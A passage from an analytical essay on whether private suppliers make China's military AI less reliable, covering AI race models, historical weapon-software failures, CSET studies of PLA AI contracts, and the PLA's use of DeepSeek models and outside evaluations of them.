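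State-owned arms makers in China often face little competition, and a firm certain of the contract has less reason to hurry. A critic of the private model could therefore argue that state ownership favors longer testing. In the example, a sole supplier would earn 9.5 − 0.3P with short testing and 8 − 0.05P with long testing, so it would choose long testing once the penalty P passed 6 million. Competition raises that threshold to at least 21 million. But the protected supplier has this advantage only if the buyer is willing to penalize it, which is doubtful because China's state conglomerates have influence over the officials who buy from them.

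Private managers may also be more inclined to gamble. Horowitz cites research on Chinese firms in which overconfidence made investment in new technology more likely, but only in high-tech fields outside state control. Because the research concerned investment rather than testing, it is weak evidence of unreliable products, but it gives some reason to think that private and state managers behave differently under the same incentives.

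The chance of being caught may depend on whether a firm is private or state-owned. If the PLA's representatives supervise private suppliers less well, as Liao and Arostegui argue, private firms will have more opportunity to cut their tests. The remedy would then be better supervision, because replacing private firms with state firms would leave the PLA with the same inexperienced inspectors.

### What the race models assume

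The best-known model of competition and AI safety, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by an equal amount.

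The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets zero. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same level of safety, s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the reduction also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

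With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams have half as much enmity, they choose complete safety. In this model, more information increases the risk, partly because a team that can see a close rival has little room for caution. When the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

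Secrecy isn't safer in every newer model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. It also describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. That would be a drawback of China's effort to attract more military suppliers, though having more suppliers also makes it easier for a buyer to drop a bad one.

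These models fit military procurement only partly. A losing bidder gets nothing even if the winner's product works, which matches the highest level of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues consider. But *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that they assume a disaster hurts all firms equally. When a military product fails, rival suppliers usually suffer no harm, and the winner may keep its payment. This could give firms less reason for caution than they have in the model.

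However, the model doesn't include a customer who inspects the product. Later models are closer to procurement. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the unsafe developer risks a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others find out about the unsafe work. If they do, nobody adopts the product and the developer earns nothing. A good acceptance trial could have the same effect on a military supplier.

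Experiments can test whether people behave as such models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

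Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply.

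This is a reason not to rely on penalties alone. The two firms in the invented example calculate exactly, but real managers may watch their competitors more closely than the size of a possible fine. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Being ahead made unsafe choices significantly less likely in one of the two fullest analyses but not in the other. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, with no customer, engineers or company rules to restrain them.

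*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome. Researchers have to establish the effect of competition in each setting, which for military AI means looking at how armed forces buy and test AI systems.

### Do armed forces insist on reliability?

Horowitz gives a reason for optimism: "militaries want their systems to work." A weapon with serious safety flaws is a poor weapon, and modern armed forces test their systems strictly. He says the difficulty of validating AI is one of the main obstacles to the American military adopting it. If buyers are this cautious, a supplier that skimps on testing is likely to lose the sale.

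Horowitz's article is mainly about nuclear weapons, however, where commanders have the strongest reasons for caution, and the same commanders may be less careful with software that sorts drone footage. Horowitz also expects overconfidence to be most dangerous when a technology is new and users haven't yet learned its limits. He says autocratic leaders who distrust their own soldiers may accept more risk from AI in their nuclear forces because it lets them rely on fewer people. Democratic governments can be impatient too. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, as saying "speed wins" about military AI.

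Scharre, an American defence analyst, agrees that armed forces have strong reasons to want robust systems, but he thinks rivalry between states can outweigh those reasons. He rejects the term "arms race" for military AI because spending is too low. One estimate put it at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget, and he later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that it was roughly 1 per cent. Even so, a government that believes it is in a race may field systems before it finishes testing them.

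Armed forces also tolerate accidents that a civilian company could not. Scharre reports that accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths among American servicemembers from 2006 to 2020. Slow procurement does not ensure safety either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from concept to first operational deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight.

In his Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz reasonably says that military AI should be compared with the performance of whatever did the job before, not judged by its failures alone. Software that misses one missile launch in ten is an improvement if tired human operators miss two in ten. Longer testing then delays that improvement, and the operators go on making mistakes in the meantime. But the comparison requires a measured error rate for the software under realistic conditions, and a supplier that has cut its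 testing cannot provide one.

A buyer who wants a reliable system may still not get one. Ding argues that the most important safety decisions come long before the final trials, and cites a study of military aviation accidents that attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. American programmes have typically followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor builds the software and the users try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so a buyer may accept the product even after finding a fault.

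This is roughly what happened with the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although Aegis had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Years earlier, an engineer at RCA, the contractor, had pressed for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings and calculate the change themselves during combat. The engineer recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

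Later trials of Aegis were no substitute because, as government auditors found, crews could often tell when and from which direction a test threat was coming. The official investigation report on the disaster ran to 153 pages and referred to the ship's captain more than 70 times, but it never mentioned the supplier, RCA. In the terms of the invented example, the chance of tracing this failure to the supplier was close to zero.

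The Patriot system shows that a known fault can remain in a deployed weapon. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks, because its software lost precision when it ran for too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training.

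Ding's contrasting case is the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, developed it in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding credits the development method. But Kessel Run belongs to the government and had no contract to win, so we can't tell from this case how much was due to the method and how much to ownership.

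The evidence is also limited because all of Ding's cases are American, the Kabul operation lasted only 17 days, and a scheduling error would have done less harm than a missile fired at the wrong aircraft. Ding also thinks commercial firms new to defence could reduce accidents, because many already develop software in short cycles, while established contractors profit from keeping the old method. If he is right, a newcomer could be the safer supplier, provided the military lets the firm's engineers work with the soldiers who will use the product.

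## The Chinese military's AI contracts of 2023 and 2024

Newcomers can make military software safer, as Ding hopes, only if the armed forces buy from them and the contracts leave time for testing. For China, the best public evidence on both conditions comes from two studies by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One covers AI contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and the other covers requests for AI products it published in those years.

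### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices by searching a much larger set of procurement documents for Chinese terms such as "machine learning" and "unmanned". They then sorted the results with a longer list of keywords and, separately, with an OpenAI language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition included drones, virtual-reality trainers, data labelling and test equipment as well as decision-making software, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. In a minority of cases, the buyer was a state-owned arms maker rather than the PLA.

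The notices named 3,789 bidders, and 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked into the ownership of the 338 that won at least two, counting each subsidiary's contracts under its parent.

| | Organisations | Contracts | Stated value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
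| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Most of these figures come directly from the study. The number of state-owned firms is calculated by subtraction. The number of their contracts is an estimate based on the contracts' total and average value and on the 21 per cent that had no published price.

Private firms won the most contracts in this group (about 48 per cent) but only about 26 per cent of the stated value. State-owned firms won about 63 per cent of the value with roughly a quarter of the contracts. Missing prices probably don't explain the difference, because the share of contracts without a price is almost the same for private firms (22 per cent) and state-owned firms (21 per cent).

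The private sector looks even larger by number of organisations, since nearly three-quarters of the 338 are private. But that number includes China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) as a single organisation, although it has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned firm. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties.

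These shares leave out the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract, whose ownership the researchers did not examine. Those organisations account for about $148 million of the $535.5 million in stated value across all the notices. The private share of the total would be about 19 per cent if none of them were private and about 47 per cent if all of them were. Their average contract was worth roughly $160,000, close to the averages for private firms and research institutions, so relatively few of them are likely to be large state-owned firms.

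Much of the state-owned firms' lead comes from the research institutes they run, which won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million. A CETC institute in Nanjing, for example, won a $5.1 million contract for a system to collect and use large amounts of data. Without the institutes' contracts, the state-owned firms' total would be about $110 million, slightly more than the private firms' total.

Private firms' share of the AI contracts that the PLA makes public is large enough to support the first link of the chain. But the contracts are small for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) exaggerates when it suggests that small AI companies might be China's most important new military asset. It also reports that Beijing SOUVI, a private firm, received contracts for drone control systems, but McFaul and colleagues say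 only that SOUVI won four contracts and advertises such systems.

Private firms (61 per cent) and state-owned firms (63 per cent) had similar bid success rates, but these figures cover only organisations that won at least twice. Roughly 2,000 bidders never won anything. If most of them were small private firms, the private sector's true success rate would be well below 61 per cent.

The PLA's published AI purchases grew between 2023 and 2024. McFaul and colleagues compared May to December of each year because some notices from January to April 2023 are missing. The number of notices rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 to 1,249. The study gives the increase as 16 per cent, perhaps from dividing by the later figure instead of the earlier one. The total stated value rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so the average contract became slightly smaller unless more of the later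 notices lacked prices. Part of the growth could come from the PLA publishing a larger share of its contracts.

### What the leading private suppliers sell

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other private firm. One was for a system to process and translate speech, and another was for an "auxiliary decision-support system". A poor translation of a foreign news broadcast would usually do little harm, but the title of the second contract gives no hint of which decisions the system supports. If it helps a commander choose where to send troops, a fault could cost lives.

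iFlytek Digital also illustrates how uncertain the label "private" can be. Its former parent, iFlytek, reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. The Georgetown researchers still count the firm as private.

PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, was also among the most successful private firms. It won $572,622 for an AI system to analyse large amounts of data and $222,111 for a simulator to train drone operators. The company also markets combat-planning software and automatic target recognition, though the study does not report that the PLA bought either. If a faulty simulator taught operators bad habits, instructors would have a chance to correct them before a real mission, but there might be no chance to correct a target-recognition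 error in combat.

PIESAT (航天宏图) wrote down 1.135 billion yuan (roughly $155 million) for 2024, according to its announcement to shareholders, *2024 年度计提信用减值损失及资产减值损失的公告* (2025). Inventories made up about 925 million yuan of this, and unpaid customer bills about 194 million. The total exceeds the stated value of all the AI contracts that the 243 private firms won in two years, so PIESAT's published military AI work must be a small part of its business. Losses this large give the company a strong reason to save on testing, but they aren't evidence that it did so, and they may have nothing to do with its military work.

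Chengdu JOUAV Automation makes vertical take-off and landing drones, and most of its 12 contracts were for drones and related equipment. The company says it has sold products to customers in 40 countries, so civilian users may have found some faults before the PLA bought anything. Those users are less likely to have flown the drones under heavy jamming, which a military user must expect.

For most of these products, the evidence shows a contract but not whether the PLA used the product. One exception is the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that Sichuan Tengden sold to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Beijing Magicode, which won three contracts, claims in its advertising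 that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training.

Most of the private firms are small. At least 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders have committed to invest. This is a crude measure of what a company can afford, but it suggests many of these suppliers could not pay a very large fine for a faulty product. The threat of losing future contracts probably matters more to them.

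### What the PLA asked for

For the study of requests, Probasco and colleagues used the same search method to find more than 9,000 notices and translated them with a language model. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and chips to later reports. They did not count the requests for each purpose because many were vague or had several. The study therefore does not show what share of the requests concerned targeting.

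Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets. One was for software to recognise camouflaged people, and others were for technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. Mistakes by either kind of system could kill people whom nobody meant to attack. A few requests were for assessing damage after a strike, where an error could lead a commander to bomb a site again unnecessarily. However, the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects, so some of the requests that seem to concern targeting, especially in space, may be for ordinary surveillance.

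Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such a system would need tests with many aircraft and poor communications, because a fault that is harmless with five drones may cause collisions with 80. A supplier with a small budget and a few months to deliver would probably have to run most of those tests in simulation.

The PLA also requested an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, replace faces and generate synthetic scenes. Such a system could do serious harm while working as intended. Better testing would not prevent that harm, so it is separate from the concern about unreliable products. Another request, for deepfake-detection software, specified four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which would let the buyer measure how well the software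 worked.

Some requests for security cameras required them to identify people from the side of the face with up to 97 per cent accuracy, or to make fewer than one erroneous capture in ten million. A buyer can reject a product that misses such a target, which gives the supplier a reason to test. But a camera that meets the target in a laboratory may fail at a base gate in heavy rain, so the test conditions matter as much as the target.

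Several of the awards that McFaul and colleagues describe were for testing tools. A drone-making subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation won a contract to develop ways to measure how well a drone's sensors work. Beijing Jiaotong University won one for software to analyse uncertainty in systems that learn by trial and error. Tsinghua University was to produce virtual targets for drones, which McFaul and colleagues think may help to stress-test targeting systems. The PLA was spending some money on finding faults. None of these three suppliers is a private firm, so they may be more independent of the companies whose products need testing.

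### Do the short deadlines mean hasty deployment?

Many of the requests set deadlines of three to six months, which is too short for the eight months of testing in the invented example above, let alone for developing the product. The PLA may be rushing unfinished systems into service, or it may be buying cheap prototypes to find out which ideas work.

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by three of the Georgetown researchers, provides some support for the first possibility. It describes China as "urgently pushing" AI into its armed forces and connecting new research with front-line operations. It also warns that the PLA may be tempted to use decision support systems to make up for inexperienced officers. Such officers would be less able to recognise bad advice, which would make software faults more dangerous.

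Small budgets, the absence of requests for major weapons, and some of the awards favour the second possibility. Tsinghua University won a contract for a "prototype system" to model behaviour, and Beijing University of Technology won one for a proof-of-concept prototype to help groups of unmanned vehicles navigate together. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA probably has low expectations for each experimental project. At the private firms' average price, six prototypes would cost about $1 million, so the PLA could afford to abandon five of them.

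Buying in this way resembles the short development cycles that Ding recommends and could improve safety, but only if the buyer gives the prototype to realistic users, records what goes wrong and is willing to drop it. A three-month project that ends with a polished demonstration may teach the PLA very little. *China's AI Arsenal* argues that even failed systems will speed up the PLA's learning, but that is likely only if officers report the failures.

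Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years. A military that wanted speed above all would have little reason to exclude the newest companies. The rule is not universal, since the PLA has requested models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. It also sets only a minimum age for the company, so an established firm can still deliver a product it has barely tested.

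Given the budgets, prototyping is the better explanation for most of the requests. That explanation is less reassuring for decision support software than for weapons. A prototype missile cannot enter general service until a factory has built many copies, which gives the buyer time for further trials. But a unit can start relying on prototype software the day it receives it, so officers might come to depend on it without anyone formally deciding that it was ready.

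Evidence of what the PLA does after delivery would settle the question. A series of trials followed by a larger order would suggest careful experimentation, while large orders a few weeks after a prototype arrived would suggest haste. The published studies contain no record of either. *China's AI Arsenal* nevertheless says the PLA "is delivering" on its ambitions, and cites drone swarms that are still in development. The evidence better supports the more cautious view of Probasco and colleagues, who had acknowledged a month earlier that they could not tell what the PLA had adopted.

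Even if the deadlines lead to hasty work, private ownership may not be the cause, because the PLA sets the deadlines and state-owned bidders have to meet them too. The private model would make the problem worse if private firms won most of the urgent work, or if they cut more tests than state-owned firms to finish on time. Probasco and colleagues did not match the requests to the winning suppliers, so their study cannot show whether either happened.

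### What the notices leave out

Even the unclassified notices are often deliberately vague. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the PLA, won almost $700,000 for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". A reader can't tell whether a failure of that algorithm would cause a minor delay or misdirect a missile.

Supplier names can be just as uninformative. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found shell companies and commercial intermediaries among the 374 companies involved. If some of the private firms in the Georgetown data are also intermediaries, they may be reselling products they did not develop and could not repair. The original maker's incentives would then be the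 ones that matter for reliability, and its name might not appear in the notice.

Neither Georgetown study counts how many contracts require tests before the PLA accepts a product. A July 2025 request for administrative software from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shows what such a requirement can look like. The work includes an upgrade to the university's system for managing graduate students. The supplier must hand over its source code, design documents, user manual and a system test report, and must accept changes to some of the requirements during the work. This was not an AI project, and a single request is not enough to establish what the PLA normally demands. A test report written by the supplier also does not replace a trial by the buyer.

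The 21 enforcement actions that SecurityWeek describes were for misconduct in bidding, not technical failures, so a supplier's penalty record is little help in judging whether its software worked.

CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes the studies as part of a continuing series. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by McFaul and Bresnick in April 2026, added requests from 2025. In one, a PLA laboratory sought 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is actively adopting" commercial language models, but acknowledge that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

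McFaul and Bresnick announced further reports on the PLA's purchases of language models and computing power, but neither was on CSET's list of recent reports in early October 2026. CSET holds both the requests and the award notices, so it could try to match them to find out whether private firms win more of the contracts with short deadlines. Researchers would need the PLA's test results to learn whether those firms also deliver less reliable products.

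## DeepSeek's models in the Chinese armed forces

Many PLA contract notices are too vague to show whose software the buyer will get. But since early 2025, dozens have named the models of DeepSeek, a private AI company in Hangzhou that became famous for R1, the open-weight model it released in January 2025. These notices let outsiders trace one commercial product at least part of the way into the armed forces.

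### The first two months

Norinco unveiled its self-driving vehicle, the P60, in February 2025, weeks after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Communist Party officials promoted the P60 as an early example of what DeepSeek could do for the military, according to a Reuters review in the Taipei Times. The unveiling does not fit any of the five stages of deployment.

It is also unclear what the model does in the P60. It might steer the vehicle, which would be an unusual job for a language model, or it might only turn a soldier's spoken order into a route for ordinary driving software. A steering error could cause the vehicle to hit someone, while a misheard order would more likely send it to the wrong place.

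Norinco can hardly have designed a vehicle in a few weeks, so it probably added the model to one it already had. Even that was quick for a state-owned company. The Jamestown Foundation, citing a 2017 study, suggests that private firms won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts because state firms tend to be slower and more cautious. The P60 is a reason not to count on state firms to be cautious.

The best evidence of early use comes from PLA hospitals. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a think-tank brief relaying a South China Morning Post story, reports that by late March 2025 the hospitals had used DeepSeek's latest models to provide military doctors with treatment plans. The brief's title calls this deployment but one of its headings calls it testing, so it is unclear whether the hospitals were trying out the models or using them routinely.

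This was "non-combat" use, but a wrong dose in a treatment plan can kill a patient. If the hospitals were using R1, they had at most about two months to test it. Whether the use was unsafe depends mainly on how carefully doctors checked the plans, which FDD does not describe.

The Nanjing National Defense Mobilization Office also issued a manual on using DeepSeek to help plan emergency evacuations. The manual shows that officials wanted people to use the model, but not that anyone relied on it in an emergency.

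### Counting the tenders

In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and other organisations in China's defence industry. China's defence ministry called the accusation that DeepSeek was helping the military a "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

Two smaller counts followed in October. Jamestown found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from PLA bodies in 2025, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The counts can all be correct, because a single document may name DeepSeek several times and the official's figure included more organisations. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

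All these numbers are small compared with the PLA's total purchasing. Jamestown says the procurement website publishes about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. Even a hundred DeepSeek documents would be only about one in 45,000 notices. But most of the notices are presumably unrelated to AI, and the PLA may have bought other DeepSeek tools without naming the model or without a public notice.

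A "DeepSeek contract" may also be mostly for equipment. Shanxi 100 Trust won defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan before the PLA banned it over falsified bids. The contracts that Jamestown describes were all for AI hardware. A buyer may take months to notice that a model gives poor advice, far longer than the minutes it can take to find a dead server.

The most alarming applications in these reviews have not even reached the request stage, and the documents describing them are evidence of what engineers and salespeople hope to do. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying aircraft. Landship, which fits AI systems to military vehicles, including Norinco's, claimed in a promotional paper that its technology could rapidly identify targets in satellite images.

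The armed forces may use DeepSeek for much more mundane work than journals propose, as Chinese police do. Police journals describe it predicting where trouble will break out, but Jamestown found that police mostly used it to draft documents and for other basic tasks.

### Cyber training, command servers and visits to Zhipu

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a joint report that includes newer procurement records. The inquiry focused on American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The report also covers the PLA's interest in the same model families.

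IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes three of the notices. In October 2024, three months before R1, the PLA wanted to run GLM models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems. It wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

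All three are requests, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. An error on an isolated training network should do little damage, although the PLA could later use the same tools in real attacks. The command system is potentially more dangerous because bad advice could lead a commander to attack the wrong place. Servers that run two models would at least let the PLA compare them on its own tasks and drop the worse one.

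The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees concluded with "moderate confidence" that Zhipu and the unit had a line of communication, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits suggest direct contact with a developer, which the PLA would not need merely to download an open-weight model, but they are not evidence of any stage of deployment.

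American officials suspect that hackers who broke into networks of the CIA and other agencies used tools that included Zhipu's models, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, a Chinese-language account of a CNN story. The FBI lists Zhipu's models among several that work with one such tool, Artex. But Artex is open source, so its use does not identify the attacker or show that the PLA was responsible. Zhipu is on an American trade blacklist and says the listing has no factual basis.

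### Does DeepSeek's own profit motive matter?

To build a military tool on an open-weight model, an integrator downloads the weights, installs them on the customer's computers, connects the model to the customer's documents or sensors, and often trains it further on military data. The integrator needs no help from the developer at any step. DeepSeek's V4, which came out in preview in April 2026, has an MIT licence, as AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* notes. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and disclaims any warranty.

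If an integrator works this way, DeepSeek earns nothing from the military contract and faces no penalty when the product fails. The integrator gains or loses instead, but it did not train the model and may be unable to fix its faults. DeepSeek would therefore not be one of the two suppliers in the hypothetical competition. The commercial pressure to skip tests would fall on the integrators, many of which are also private firms.

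DeepSeek's civilian business can still affect soldiers indirectly. If competition for civilian customers leads the company to release a model too early, every military copy will start with the same faults. If DeepSeek later corrects them, a closed military network will keep running the old version until somebody installs the new one, and the integrator's changes will then need testing again.

Commercial developers sometimes pay for more scrutiny than the law obviously requires. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek commissioned an outside safety evaluation of an updated V4 Pro and had no power to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, so it did not depend on the results. This suggests that private developers do not always avoid tests that might embarrass them. But an evaluation of the model DeepSeek published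 does not cover a copy that an integrator has altered for the military.

A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to Chinese military and intelligence work and would probably continue to do so. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. The department may have classified evidence, but the public tenders cannot confirm or refute its claim, because a military unit can request a tool based on DeepSeek whether or not the company is willing to help.

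The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models does not by itself show that the company willingly supports the military, because others can use the models without the company's consent. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). That does not imply that DeepSeek helped them. Better evidence of willing support for the PLA would be a contract with the company, visits by its engineers to military sites, or PLA access to a model the company had not released.

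American lawmakers have asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek and 16 other companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). A listing would restrict the Pentagon's dealings with DeepSeek but would not stop the PLA from using weights that are already public.

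The developers' consent may matter more in the future. In November 2026, Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed restricting exports of the most capable models. If the leading companies stop publishing weights, the PLA will need their cooperation to use their newest models, though it can keep running the older ones. The developers' reasons to test or to hurry would then directly affect military products.

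### The faults Chinese researchers found

Some of the most specific criticism of DeepSeek comes from inside the Chinese military. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy found R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and aircraft, according to Jamestown. They considered V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, more suitable, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as over-aggressive target assignments. Following such advice could cause deaths that a more cautious plan would have avoided.

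Jamestown's account of the models' sizes is puzzling, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions both have 671 billion parameters. R1 needs more computing for each answer because it works through a long chain of reasoning first. The researchers may have been referring to this difference, or they may have tested smaller versions.

Evaluators at defence research institutes also found that the models' response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. Irregular delays matter most in air defence. A system that usually answers in two seconds but occasionally takes twenty may miss an incoming missile, even if its average response time is good.

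Finally, the evaluators complained that the tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions. If a model assigns targets sensibly in 20 trials out of 20, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Bringing that upper limit down to 1 per cent would take about 300 trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble real operations, which is hard to arrange for a hypothetical war.

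Some Chinese analysts worry more about security, including hostile tampering with open-source code and data leaks. Supporters of wide deployment propose remedies such as stronger login checks and watermarks that trace a model's origin. These would help keep out intruders and altered copies, but they would not catch bad advice from a genuine copy.

The main papers that Jamestown cites on the performance faults appeared in June 2025, about five months after R1. So at least some people in the military noticed the problems quickly, which weakens the claim that the PLA fails to catch poor products. It is unclear whether the officers who sought command servers in January 2026 had read the criticism or required any fixes. Jamestown also gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how often V3 misassigned targets.

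Other researchers have published far more flattering results. Those at Xi'an Technological University claim to have processed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds instead of 48 hours. Their claim concerns only speed, and the speed is odd because it works out at about 5 milliseconds per scenario, less time than a large language model normally takes to write one sentence. Either a great many copies were running at once or simpler software did most of the processing.

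The comparison's figure for human planners is also odd. Forty-eight hours for 10,000 scenarios allows 17 seconds for each, which is too short for any planning staff to properly assess terrain and troop positions. If the software misjudged even 1 per cent of the scenarios, it would produce 100 wrong assessments in under a minute, and officers would need much longer to find them.

### What outside tests measure

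Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, foreigners can test the models too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It used nine sets of test questions in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then estimated each model's underlying ability from which tasks the model solved and how difficult they were, a method similar to that used for standardised school tests.

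| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability score | about 800 (±28) | GPT-5.5: 1,260; Claude Opus 4.6: 999; GPT-5.4 mini: 749 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | Claude Opus 4.6: 91% |
| Repairing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | GPT-5.5: 81% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | about 32% | GPT-5.5: 71% |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested but was about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's technical report had placed the model closer to them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI may have a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a steady gap between the two countries, whereas CAISI sees a widening one.

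Takoekino's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026) points out that two of the nine sets of questions are private, so outsiders can't reproduce the results, and that V4 Pro lagged most on those two. This doesn't mean CAISI's figures are wrong, and keeping questions private also prevents developers from training their models on them in advance.

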